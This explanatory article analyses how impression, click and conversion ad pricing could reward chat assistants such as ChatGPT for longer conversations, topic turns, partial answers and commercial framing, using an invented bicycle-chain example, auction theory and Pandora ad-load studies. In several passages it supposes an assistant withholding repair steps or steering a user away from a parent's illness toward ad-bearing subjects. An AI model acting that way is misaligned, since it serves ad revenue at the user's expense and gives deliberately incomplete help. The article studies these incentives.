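# What impression, click and conversion pricing reward in an ad-funded chat assistant

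## How ads are sold and shown in a chat assistant

An ad-funded chat assistant is a conversational AI program that people can use free or cheaply because the company behind it sells advertising next to the replies. The main example is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which has carried ads since February 2026. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualised ad revenue at $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure followed a Cyber Monday spike, and the rate before the holiday season was $2 billion.

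Websites have sold ads by the view, by the click and by the sale for more than twenty years. But a search engine mostly lists pages that other people wrote, while a chat assistant writes the text that appears beside the ad. The company can therefore influence how fully the assistant answers, whether it stays on the subject and whether it mentions things to buy. Which of these choices earn the company more depends on whether the advertiser pays for views, clicks or sales.

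The host is the company that runs the assistant and sells the ads. The assistant is the conversational model that writes the replies. The host's ad system is separate software that chooses, prices and places the ads.

### What the advertiser pays for

An impression is one display of one ad to one user. Two ads under a single reply make two impressions, and so does the same ad under two replies. A click is when the user follows the ad, usually to the advertiser's website. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants the user to take after seeing the ad, such as making a purchase or signing up.

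Each of these events can carry a price:

- CPM, "cost per mille", is the price of a thousand impressions. At a CPM of $25, one impression costs the advertiser two and a half cents.
- CPC is the price of one click. Impressions that nobody clicks cost nothing.
- CPA, "cost per action" or "cost per acquisition", is the price of one conversion. Clicks that lead to no purchase or sign-up cost nothing either.

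The billed event is the one that triggers the charge. Moving it from the impression towards the purchase shifts risk from the advertiser to the host. Under CPM, the advertiser pays even if every user ignores the ad. Under CPA, the host goes unpaid if the ad is dull, or if the ad is excellent but the advertiser's shop is badly run.

Conversions are harder to count than clicks because they happen on the advertiser's site, where the host cannot see them. The advertiser has to report them back, either through a pixel (a snippet of code on its web pages) or through a direct data feed. The rule for deciding which ad, if any, gets credit for a conversion is called attribution. In the simple case, the credit goes to the ad that the user clicked shortly before buying. A host may also count view-through conversions, where the user saw the ad and bought without clicking it.

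The delivery goal is the outcome the ad system optimizes for. It can differ from what the advertiser pays for. For example, an advertiser can ask for purchases but pay for clicks.

### The auction

Hosts rarely post a fixed price for an impression, click or conversion. Instead, when a reply has room for an ad, the ad system holds an auction among the advertisers who might want the place. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the ChatGPT version as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction".

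In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A seller might want this because, as the economist William Vickrey showed in 1961, bidders have no reason to offer less than the item is worth to them when their own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay.

Relevance weighting means that the ad system multiplies each bid by a measure of how well the ad fits. OpenAI describes the measure only loosely, as "expected relevance and outcomes". Search engines have commonly used the predicted click rate, and a small example with that weight shows the mechanism. Suppose a phone company and a bicycle shop both want the place under a reply about bicycles:

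| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Score (bid × click rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company | $5 | 0.4% | 2 cents |
| Bicycle shop | $4 | 1% | 4 cents |

The bicycle shop wins with the lower bid. If a user clicks, the shop pays the smallest amount that would have matched the phone company's score, which is 2 cents divided by 1%, or $2. Without the phone company in the auction, the price would drop to the host's minimum.

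The weighting spares users some irrelevant ads. It also benefits the host, because a high bid on an ad that nobody clicks brings in nothing. The score is the revenue the host could expect from one impression if the winner paid its full bid.

Vickrey's result covers auctions for a single ad place. OpenAI has also tried putting several advertisers into one sponsored unit, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*, and it sells those places by second-price auction too. The usual way to extend the rule to several places is to charge each winner just enough to beat the bidder below, but honest bidding is then not always the best strategy.

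### ChatGPT's ads

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 with logged-in adults in the United States. The ads appear only on the Free tier and on Go, the cheapest subscription (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI doesn't show them to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day. OpenAI's rules for the test also kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics.

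The standard ad sits below the reply under a "sponsored" label. It has the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a line or two of description, a picture and a link. OpenAI has since added other formats. In September it started testing Sponsored Agents, where a click opens a chat with an agent that a business sponsors (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October it introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

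Advertisers write a "context hint", a plain-language description of the conversations in which their product might be relevant, instead of bidding on exact keywords as they can on a search engine. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the ad system then chooses an ad. It turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its content) and uses these to look for closely matching ads. A language model reads the chat and suggests candidate ads. Filters then remove ads that break a policy, fall outside the advertiser's targeting or have run out of budget. An auction picks the winner and sets the price, and a last check can suppress an ad that is unsuitable or arrives too late. The ad system runs separately from the model that writes the answer, and OpenAI says ads do not influence what ChatGPT tells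 people.

The test became a large business within the year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries. It also reports that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, though that number includes under-18s and subscribers to the more expensive plans, who see no ads.

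### From impressions to clicks and conversion goals

At first OpenAI sold only impressions, at a CPM of about $60, and asked advertisers to commit $200,000 to $250,000. According to Quartz, selling by the impression needs no click-tracking, so OpenAI could sign up big brands quickly. But it largely kept out advertisers who judge a campaign by its sales, and they account for most digital ad spending.

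The price then fell. In late March StackAdapt, an ad-buying firm that works with OpenAI, offered selected buyers CPMs as low as $15, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. By mid-April some deals were closing at about $25. These figures come from press reports of particular spring deals. They are not averages, and they are weak evidence of prices at the end of the year.

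Click pricing appeared in the same month. Screenshots of OpenAI's buying tool showed bids of $3 to $5 per click, and the minimum commitment fell to $50,000. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) formally announced click pricing on 5 May, together with a self-service Ads Manager and tools for measuring conversions. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* reported that OpenAI also dropped the $50,000 minimum, which let in small businesses. OpenAI still suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5. Because the auction is second-price, the bid is the most an advertiser would pay for a click, and the actual price may be lower.

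OpenAI added conversion goals over the summer. Under its *Billing & Payment* terms, an advertiser can have the ad system aim at conversions, but pays per click (oCPC) or per impression (oCPM), never per conversion. MediaPost's *OpenAI Betas Conversion Campaigns* reported that the goals started in early June and relayed a description of them as a way to pay only when the user buys something, which is wrong for the product OpenAI now sells. Paying per conversion (CPA) remains common elsewhere, such as in affiliate marketing, where a website earns a commission on each sale it refers.

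By the end of August, click bidding and bidding aimed at outcomes made up most campaigns, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI gave no split by revenue, so impression sales may account for a larger or smaller share of revenue than of campaigns.

### Other assistants

Practice elsewhere differs a good deal, and for some products the latest firm information is months old.

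- **Copilot:** Microsoft fills its assistant's ad places from campaigns that advertisers already run with it, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide last reviewed in August.
- **AI Mode:** Google already sells ads in this conversational version of its search engine, and in late October it announced ads in ten more countries and, in the United States, under answers to follow-up questions, as Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reported.
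- **Gemini:** Google was preparing in early December to bring ads to its assistant app and to use conversations to spot commercial intent, according to Adegbola (2026), in *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app*.
- **Meta AI:** Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram since December 2025, but whether it sells places inside the assistant is less clear.
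- **Grok:** Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay for a place in Grok's suggestions, and it is unclear how far that plan had got by late 2026.
- **Perplexity:** The company tried sponsored follow-up questions in 2024 and 2025, gave up advertising over worries about trust, and was still out of it in August 2026.
- **Claude:** Anthropic was promoting its assistant as ad-free in April 2026, after a Super Bowl campaign built on that promise.

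### Indirect reward

In the standard ChatGPT arrangement, advertisers pay for impressions and clicks, not for longer conversations or unfinished answers. But if longer conversations produce more impressions, a host that sells impressions earns more when conversations run longer.

A payment scheme indirectly rewards a behaviour if the behaviour raises the host's expected ad revenue, whether or not anyone intends it to. A direct reward would be a payment for the behaviour itself, such as a fee for naming a brand in the reply. Rewards are relative to what else the assistant could have written, so a reply that earns two cents is rewarded if the alternative earns one and penalised if the alternative earns five.

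The definition concerns money only, and it is easy to slide from there to conclusions about the assistant. Three questions need separate answers:

1. Which behaviours raise revenue? Prices, rates and some auction theory settle this, and the answer does not depend on how the host trained its model.
2. Does that revenue reach the assistant? This turns on the host's own practice, such as what its engineers train the model to do, which product changes its managers keep, and whether the people making those decisions look at the ad figures.
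3. What do assistants actually do? Only tests and records of use can show it.

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. A host could train its assistant only on whether users got the help they wanted, even if the host profits from unfinished answers. An assistant without ads might still recommend products often, because the text it learned from contains many product recommendations.

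### Five replies to one question

A single example makes the payment schemes easier to compare. A user asks a chat assistant why a bicycle chain slips. The usual causes are a worn chain or worn sprockets, gears out of adjustment, or a stiff link in the chain. Some of these take a few minutes to fix at home and some call for new parts. The assistant could reply in any of five ways:

| Reply | What the assistant writes | Expected impressions | Click rate per impression | Conversion rate per click |
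|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A complete answer: the likely causes, how to tell them apart and how to fix each | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| B | A partial answer and a follow-up question | 3 | 0.5% | 2% |
| C | An answer, then a turn to planning a cycling tour | 4 | 0.6% | 1% |
| D | Advice to replace the parts | 1 | 3% | 8% |
| E | A diagnosis without the repair steps | 1 | 5% | 2% |

The rates are invented rather than measured from ChatGPT or any other assistant, and different guesses would give different results. The prices are $25 CPM, $3 CPC and $60 CPA. The CPM matches some of the ChatGPT deals reported in April. The CPC is the bottom of OpenAI's suggested bid range, treated here as the price paid. The CPA is also invented, since ChatGPT has no such price, and it matches the $60 launch CPM by coincidence.

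Expected impressions are the average number of ads shown to each user, taken over many users who get the same reply. Ad load is the number of ads shown per reply or per conversation, and the example fixes it at one ad per reply. Reply A settles the matter, so the user sees one ad and leaves. After reply B, some users leave at once and others stay for several more rounds, so users see three ads on average.

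Showing more than one ad per conversation is already normal in some chat assistants. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*, describes a test by the search journalist Barry Schwartz, who asked AI Mode which folding phone to buy. The answer ended with questions for him, including whether he used an iPhone or an Android phone, and a row of sponsored phones appeared below it. He replied that he loved iPhones and asked about a case, and a second sponsored row appeared. More ads came after his third and fourth follow-ups. The test shows that a follow-up question can lead to another ad, though nothing in it suggests that AI Mode asked its question for that purpose.

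Reply B has a low click rate on the assumption that users pay less attention to each ad in the middle of an exchange. Reply C contains a topic turn, which means it moves the conversation to a new subject. It keeps the user longest, but someone thinking idly about a tour is less likely to buy that day. Reply D uses commercial framing, which means it treats the question as one to be solved by buying something, and its readers click with a purchase already in mind. Reply E gets the most clicks because the user knows what is wrong but still cannot fix it. Few of those users buy, because most want instructions.

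The profitable replies can also be good ones. If the chain is worn out, reply D is correct, and a good mechanic might ask the follow-up question in reply B.

The example also simplifies in ways that could change the results. It keeps prices the same across all five replies, whereas in a real auction, reply C would also attract bids from travel companies. It counts only conversions that follow a click. It covers only one conversation, so it leaves out the user who gets reply E, finds the repair steps on another site, and asks the next question somewhere else.

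## Paying per impression and the reward for longer conversations

When advertisers pay by the impression, the host's revenue is the product of four numbers:

revenue = conversations × replies per conversation × ads per reply × price per impression

A million conversations of three replies each, with an ad under half the replies and a CPM of $25, bring in $37,500. That amount doesn't depend on how many users click or buy. Clicks and purchases do affect later revenue, because an advertiser who sees no sales will probably bid less next month. They also guide the choice of ad when a campaign billed by impression has a conversion goal.

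The assistant's behaviour can change all four numbers. Ending with a question ("Would you like a maintenance schedule?") invites another reply, as does giving the causes now and leaving the repairs for the next reply. A warm, sociable tone may bring the user back, which adds conversations. The choice of subject affects the other two numbers, because some subjects attract many advertisers and others attract none. Developers can make conversations longer by training chatbots for engagement, so a host has some control over these numbers.

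A small change in how often users continue can make a large difference to the length of conversations. Suppose the user continues after each reply with the same probability, q. The average conversation then has 1/(1 − q) replies, which is two when q is 1/2, three when q is 2/3, and four when q is 3/4. Going from two replies to three takes a rise in q of about 17 percentage points, but going from three to four takes only about 8. A host whose users already talk at length therefore gains more from the same rise in q than a host whose users leave after one answer.

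OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. In August 2025 the company added reminders to take a break during long sessions. But *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that the product is useful. The promise doesn't cover these return visits, which impression pricing also rewards. They add conversations, and an impression earns as much in a new conversation as in an old one.

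### What the five replies earn

At the example's CPM of $25, or 2.5 cents per impression, the five replies to the bicycle question earn:

| Reply | Expected impressions | Revenue per user |
|---|---|---|
| A: complete answer | 1 | 2.5 cents |
| B: partial answer and a question | 3 | 7.5 cents |
| C: answer, then a cycling tour | 4 | 10 cents |
| D: advice to replace the parts | 1 | 2.5 cents |
| E: diagnosis without the repair | 1 | 2.5 cents |

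The topic turn brings in the most revenue, four times as much as the complete answer. Telling the user to buy parts or leaving out the repair steps brings in nothing more, because extra clicks earn no money.

A live auction would weaken that last result, because a parts shop would probably bid more to appear under reply D, whose reader is about to need parts, than under a general explanation. But reply D would need a CPM of $100 to earn as much as reply C from a single ad, and even at launch OpenAI charged only about $60.

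### Why a change of subject pays

Reply C earns the most because the user stays longest. But changing the topic can also raise revenue in a conversation of fixed length, by making it easier to sell ads on the remaining replies.

OpenAI matches ads to the conversation, so a chat about a slipping bicycle chain interests sellers of bicycle parts and perhaps few others. Hotels, airlines, luggage makers and insurers may also bid once the chat turns to a bicycle tour. Because the second-highest bid sets the price, the extra bidders can raise it even if the highest bid stays the same.

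A new subject also helps the host avoid repeating ads. Advertisers often set frequency caps, which limit how many times one person can get the same ad in a day or a week. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how this affected Pandora, an American internet radio service that plays audio ads between songs. Heavy listeners often used up every ad aimed at them, and Pandora then played more music instead. Pandora aimed ads at listeners by traits such as age, sex and city, so a change of music brought no new ads, whereas a chat assistant that matches ads to the subject can show new ones when the subject changes.

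The gain is clearest when the conversation leaves a subject on which the host sells no ads. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (version of 20 November 2026) rule out ads in conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. They also exclude political persuasion, grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Much depends on whether the subject is central to the conversation, so a passing mention does not necessarily remove the ads. Framing the subject as fictional or educational does not automatically restore them.

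These rules are looser than those at launch. In April OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Ads may now appear with a general question about dental implants, but not in a conversation about the user's own cancer.

Suppose a user exchanges ten messages with the assistant about a parent's illness. The host sells no ads in that conversation. If the assistant instead changes the subject to booking the journey home after its fifth reply, and an ad appears under each of the remaining five, the conversation earns 12.5 cents. The user may have wanted to keep talking about the illness. In practice the gain is less certain, because OpenAI considers the conversation and not only the latest message when placing ads, and the illness may still be central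 after the subject changes.

The placement rules also limit what a host can earn from a sociable assistant. If OpenAI's filters detect that a user is emotionally dependent on the assistant, the conversations that show this should stop carrying ads, though the same user's chats about recipes or software can still carry them.

Two features of ChatGPT's ads make topic turns less valuable. With personalisation on, the ad system can draw on past chats, so someone who planned a tour last week may see a travel ad under the question about the chain. The system also matches ads loosely to the conversation. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026) compares ads with the replies above them and rates only 38% as on topic, with another 58% in a neighbouring category. Search Engine Journal reported that SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software, found that 14% of the ad impressions in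 its July sample were no closer to their own prompt than to a random one. If loosely related ads can appear under a reply, the host has less need for the conversation to reach the right subject.

### What another reply costs

Each reply uses computing power, whether or not an ad appears below it. Another reply adds to profit only if

chance of carrying ads × number of ads × price per impression > computing cost

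Estimates of the cost per question are rough. In March, Harvey (2026) put it at about a third of a cent in *ChatGPT's Free Ride Is Over*. He describes that as the cost of electricity alone, so the full cost could be higher.

OpenAI's prices for enterprise customers give something closer to an upper limit on the cost of a reply. GPT-6 Sol costs them $10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that it writes and $2 per million that it reads. At those prices, a 400-token reply in a conversation that already runs to 3,000 tokens would cost 1 cent, or about half a cent if the system has cached the earlier text. OpenAI's cost for free users is probably lower, because these are selling prices and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*, OpenAI moved free users to a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in August.

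At 2.5 cents per impression, a reply that costs a third of a cent breaks even if it has a 13% chance of carrying an ad, while one that costs a cent needs a 40% chance.

The table below shows the earlier figures, in cents per user, after subtracting a third of a cent per reply. The first reply always includes an ad, and later replies include one at the rate shown on the left.

| Later replies with an ad | A: complete answer | B: partial answer | C: topic turn |
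|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.17 | 6.50 | 8.67 |
| 25% | 2.17 | 2.75 | 3.04 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 1.75 | 1.54 |

When few ads appear under the later replies, the order reverses. The complete answer earns the most and the topic turn the least, because the host pays for three more replies and sells almost no ads beside them.

Replies also cost more in very long conversations, because the model has to take the earlier text into account each time. At the cached price for GPT-6 Sol, 50,000 tokens of earlier conversation add 1 cent to the cost of each reply.

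Across all free users, ads do not yet cover the cost of the replies. In an October working paper, the marketing researchers Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze estimated ad revenue at about $1 per free user a year and the computing cost at about $5 (reported in Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). Five dollars pays for 1,500 replies at a third of a cent each, so the average reply earned less than a tenth of a cent. Ad revenue has grown quickly, but the $3 billion annualised rate of early December is roughly $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, still only half the estimated cost.

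These averages cover replies with and without ads. A reply with an ad earns 2.5 cents, several times its computing cost, while a reply without one earns nothing. At present costs, impression pricing therefore rewards longer conversations on subjects that advertisers want and penalises them on other subjects. This may change, because OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply about $40 per free user, according to Kaiser and Schulze. If computing costs stayed the same, the average reply would then earn about eight times its cost.

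### Empty ad places and falling prices

Measurements of how often ChatGPT's replies carry ads vary widely. SE Ranking tried 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on 23 July and got an ad on 26% of them. Later that month Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found ads on 77% of the replies it tracks for its clients. Both samples lean towards commercial subjects, so the rate for homework help or poems is probably lower. Still, more than 40% of the impressions in Seer's data came from people who were learning about a subject or asking for advice, and not yet comparing products. A conversation can therefore earn impression revenue before the user wants to buy anything.

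An ad slot may stay empty because no advertiser wants it or because the host holds it back. In the first months of ads in ChatGPT, the main cause seems to have been OpenAI holding slots back. Digiday's *As OpenAI’s ChatGPT ad delivery improves* describes one advertising executive who could spend only $2,500 of a $250,000 commitment in four weeks. OpenAI was screening conversations and ads strictly before each auction and, according to one attendee at an industry meeting, had included less than 10% of the eligible users in the pilot. By May more ads were getting through, and buyers said that users saw an ad with the answer to a question and another ad when they asked a follow-up.

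While advertisers have more money than they can spend on the available ad slots, the assistant's operator can sell an ad in almost any additional suitable reply. Once slots outnumber willing advertisers, later replies are worth less. OpenAI has since signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic to fill unused ad space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. The two companies' software lets advertisers buy slots across many sites.

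Selling more impressions can also lower the price of each one. Suppose advertisers have a fixed $1 million to spend in a month, and the host sells 40 million impressions at a CPM of $25. If longer conversations raise the total to 50 million and advertisers don't increase their budgets, the CPM falls to $20. The host still earns $1 million but pays for more computing. The bicycle example holds the price constant, which is reasonable for a single conversation but not for a change in how the assistant answers everyone.

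Real markets are rarely this strict, because advertisers' budgets respond to results. ChatGPT's price history is little help in judging the size of the effect. The CPM fell by more than half in the spring, but PPC Land pointed out at the time that ChatGPT did not yet have a live auction. The early prices came from negotiated minimums and test budgets, and they might have fallen without any increase in supply.

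### Message limits

A limit on free messages can remove the reward for length. If a user can send twenty messages in five hours and always uses all twenty, a follow-up question from the assistant cannot add a reply, because it replaces something else the user would have asked. The host would still gain from subjects with more advertisers, but not from splitting an answer in two.

OpenAI used to limit how much free ChatGPT accounts could use its GPT-5.5 model in each five-hour window. In August 2026 it stopped limiting text messages for Free and Go accounts, though Engadget noted that limits on images, files and voice would remain. In its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, OpenAI now promises unlimited everyday text messages, subject to safeguards against abuse.

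OpenAI presented the change as a way to widen access to AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers*. The article also reports OpenAI's finding that people send 50% more messages a day after six months of use, so the old limit would have restricted established users most. With the change, longer text chats can bring in more impressions.

Free users who turn ads off still face lower limits. When they reach one, ChatGPT may offer more access if they turn ads back on, according to OpenAI's help page. This fits the cost calculation, since a reply that can't carry an ad costs money and earns no ad revenue. Anthropic sells no ads in Claude, and its *About Free Claude Usage* describes a limit on free use that resets every five hours.

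### Several ads under one reply

A host can also earn more without extra turns. OpenAI's test of sponsored units with several advertisers creates more ad space in the same conversation, as MarTech noted, although the test covered only a small share of ChatGPT's ads. If three advertisers shared the unit under reply A, the complete answer, and each paid 2.5 cents, it would earn 7.5 cents, the same as reply B, at a third of the computing cost. In practice, each advertiser would probably pay less for a shared unit because they would also share the user's attention.

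Under the formula, a host that shows more ads per reply has more reason to prolong conversations. Because the terms multiply, showing three ads per reply instead of one makes each further reply worth three times as much. If the price held, the break-even chance of carrying ads would fall from 13% to about 4%. More ads per reply weaken the reward for length only if they use up advertisers' budgets or drive users away.

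### How Pandora's listeners responded to more ads

The best evidence on whether ads drive users away comes from an experiment Pandora ran on almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016, which Goli and colleagues analysed. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to three, four or six commercial breaks an hour, with breaks that had one ad, had two ads, or alternated between one and two. Each of the nine combinations had about 1.8 million listeners, and a control group of 18 million kept Pandora's usual schedule of four breaks an hour, averaging 1.5 ads each. Listeners stayed in the same group for all 21 months.

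The heaviest schedule offered 126% more ad places an hour than the lightest but delivered only 84% more ads, about 5.0 an hour compared with 2.7. The difference in ads delivered was smaller because Pandora could not fill every place and the experiment changed only its mobile apps.

Each additional ad per hour reduced listening time by 2.1% in the final month, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points. The relation was nearly linear. Listeners responded mainly to the total number of ads, with at most a slight preference for short, frequent breaks over long, rare ones.

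Listeners responded slowly to changes in the number of ads. In the first month or two, a 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02%, but by the end of the experiment the reduction was 0.07%. The effect grew for 12 to 15 months before mostly leveling off. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024) reports a similar delay in a second Pandora experiment with more than seven million users.

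Even so, the losses were small compared with the increase in ads. Multiplying ads per hour by hours of listening suggests that the group with the most ads per hour heard about a third more ads in total than the control group, although it listened nearly 3% less. Each extra ad per hour also raised the share of listeners with a paid, ad-free subscription by about 0.14 percentage points. The researchers' agreement with Pandora barred them from publishing a full comparison of costs and benefits, so the published results don't show which schedule earned the most.

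ChatGPT's standard ads sit below the reply and don't interrupt it, so users may mind them less than listeners mind a break in the music. Pandora's experiment also varied only the ads, not the music, so it gives no direct evidence about split answers or topic turns. Still, a host that tested longer conversations for a month would see the extra impressions at once, but if its users reacted as slowly as Pandora's did, it would see only about a third of the eventual loss.

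A host that measured only how long each conversation lasted might also miss most of the loss. Only 18% of the fall in listening came from fewer hours on the days when people listened. The rest came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped altogether. For a chat assistant, the equivalent would be fewer conversations.

If a quarter of later replies carry ads, as in the middle row of the earlier table, reply B earns 2.75 cents a visit after computing costs and reply A earns 2.17. A host that gave everyone the partial answer would lose this advantage if users came back 21% less often. With an ad under every reply, visits would have to fall by two thirds to erase the advantage. Pandora's listeners reacted to ads far less strongly than either of these drops, but a half-finished answer may annoy people more than an ad does.

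There is still little evidence from ChatGPT itself. In March, about six weeks after the ads began, OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that users rarely dismissed the ads. Rijo reported on a study by Kaiser and Schulze, who compared countries that got ads with European Union countries that did not yet have them. They estimated that the unpaid visits ChatGPT sends to online shops fell by 6 to 8% when ads arrived. People may have used ChatGPT less, or some may have clicked an ad instead of a link in the answer. The data ended on 22 August, less than seven months after the first ads appeared, and Pandora's listeners were still adjusting at that stage.

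## Paying per click and the reward for answers that leave a reason to click

When advertisers pay by the click, the host's revenue is

revenue = impressions × click rate × price per click

Longer conversations still help the host, because each additional ad is another chance of a click. But the host can now also earn more from a conversation of the same length if the reply makes people more likely to click. Someone who clicks probably expects the advertiser's website to offer something that the reply did not.

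### The five replies at $3 a click

At $3 per click, the five replies to the question about the slipping bicycle chain earn:

| Reply | Clicks per 100 users | Revenue per user |
|---|---|---|
| A: complete answer | 1 | 3 cents |
| B: partial answer and a question | 1.5 | 4.5 cents |
| C: answer, then a cycling tour | 2.4 | 7.2 cents |
| D: advice to replace the parts | 3 | 9 cents |
| E: diagnosis without the repair | 5 | 15 cents |

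The diagnosis without the repair steps now earns the most, five times as much as the complete answer, though the two earned the same under impression pricing. The topic turn in reply C, which earned the most per impression sold, drops to third because its ads get few clicks.

Reply E's lead depends on its invented click rate of 5%. Below 3%, reply D would earn more than reply E, and below 2.4%, reply C would too. Measured averages are much lower. *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S* (Southern, 2026) reports data from a Similarweb panel in which the click rate on ChatGPT ads passed 1% in four countries but not in the United States. These averages cover answers of every kind, so they don't show how much more often people click when an answer is incomplete.

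Click pricing also makes long conversations a riskier source of income. Suppose again that each reply costs a third of a cent to compute and that only a quarter of later replies carry ads. After computing costs, the complete answer earns 2.67 cents, the topic turn 1.82 cents and the partial answer 1.25 cents. Under impression pricing with the same shortage of ads, both longer conversations still earned more than the complete answer.

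### When extra clicks raise revenue

The example fixes the price of a click at $3, but in an auction the price can change with the click rate. The ad system has to predict that rate before it shows the ad, typically from how often people have clicked the same ad and similar ads in similar places. OpenAI says its system considers signals such as the context and intent of the conversation, the ad's text and its landing page.

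In the earlier auction, a bicycle shop bidding $4 per click beat a phone company bidding $5. The shop still wins at other click rates, but the price it pays can change:

| Click rate, phone company | Click rate, bicycle shop | Price per click | Revenue per impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1% | $2.00 | 2 cents |
| 2% | 5% | $2.00 | 10 cents |
| 0.4% | 5% | $0.40 | 2 cents |

In the second row, the reply makes both ads five times as likely to get a click, and revenue rises fivefold. In the third row, the reply helps only the shop's ad, so the shop gets five times as many clicks at a fifth of the price per click, and the host earns nothing extra. On average, the host's revenue from one impression equals the runner-up's score, so a reply raises revenue only if it also makes the runner-up's ad more likely to be clicked.

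Leaving out the repair steps might do that if the two leading bidders were a parts shop and a repair service, since both sell a way to finish the repair. It would have little effect if the runner-up sold phones. The 15 cents for reply E therefore depends on several advertisers being able to supply what the answer leaves out.

The host can also gain for a while if its predictions lag behind the real click rate. Suppose the ad system still predicts that 1% of users will click the shop's ad when 5% do. The shop then pays $2 for each click, and the host earns 10 cents per impression until the system corrects its estimate.

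### Free answers compete with ads

The idea that a good free answer can cost an ad-funded company money is older than chat assistants. Google's founders described it as graduate students, in an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998). They expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

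One of Brin and Page's examples was a major search engine that did not return a large airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad linked to that search. A better search engine would have put the homepage in the free results, and the airline might have stopped paying for the ad. Brin and Page didn't show that the search engine had left the page out on purpose. They argued more generally that people need fewer ads to find what they want when the free results are better. They also thought some advertising would survive any improvement, because companies would still pay to win customers from a rival or introduce something new.

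Economists later turned this argument into models. In White (2013), *Search Engines*, a single search engine shows free links beside ads. Good free links attract users, but some lead to merchants who sell the same product as the advertisers. This competition lowers the product's price, so advertisers make less from each customer and can pay the search engine less. In the paper's 2008 version, White concludes that a monopoly search engine has a reason to hold back some quality even if providing it would cost nothing.

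The 2013 version also gives a reason to doubt that advertising always makes results worse. White assumes there that quality costs money and examines how much the search engine would spend on it. The search engine improves quality mainly to attract people who are undecided about using it, because improvements don't bring in anyone who would have searched anyway. It therefore spends more on quality than would be best for society if undecided people value quality more than the average user does, and too little if they value it less.

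In the bicycle question, White's mechanism works through the advertiser's bid. If the assistant mentions a cheap local repair workshop that doesn't advertise, the parts shop advertised below the reply may sell less or have to cut its prices. Each click is then worth less to the shop, even if just as many people click, so it bids less.

Greg Taylor modelled the effect on clicks in *Essays on New Internet Marketplaces*. In his model, a search engine shows one free link and one ad. A link's quality is the chance that it gives the user what they need. Users know the quality of both links, click the better one first and stop once they are satisfied. It costs the search engine nothing to make the free link as good as technology allows, so it would hold back quality only to protect its ad revenue.

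Suppose the ad would satisfy 60% of users. If the free link satisfies 90%, users try it first and only the remaining 10% click the ad. If the free link satisfies slightly fewer than 60%, everyone clicks the ad first, so the search engine sells ten times as many clicks. A monopolist in the model therefore never makes the free link better than the ad.

### When competition restores the quality of answers

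A second search engine changes the result. If both show the same ad, a user who has clicked it on one has no reason to click it on the other. Each search engine then needs users to visit it first, and they will if its free link is better than the other's. Taylor shows that with at least one competitor, the free link is always at least as good as the ad.

The free link may still be no better than the ad. Suppose two search engines each have half the users, and the free link and the ad both satisfy 60% of them. Users don't mind which they try first, so assume they all start with the ad, which suits the search engines best. Each search engine then sells ad clicks to 50% of all users. If one made its free link slightly better, it would attract everyone, but they would click the free link first and only 40% would go on to the ad. It would sell fewer ad clicks, so it doesn't improve the link.

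If the ad satisfied only 30% of users, the same improvement would raise sales from 50% of users to about 70%, and competition would push quality up. More competitors would also push quality up. With five search engines, each starts with only a fifth of the users and has more to gain from attracting the rest, so the free link stays as poor as the ad only if the ad satisfies at least 80% of users.

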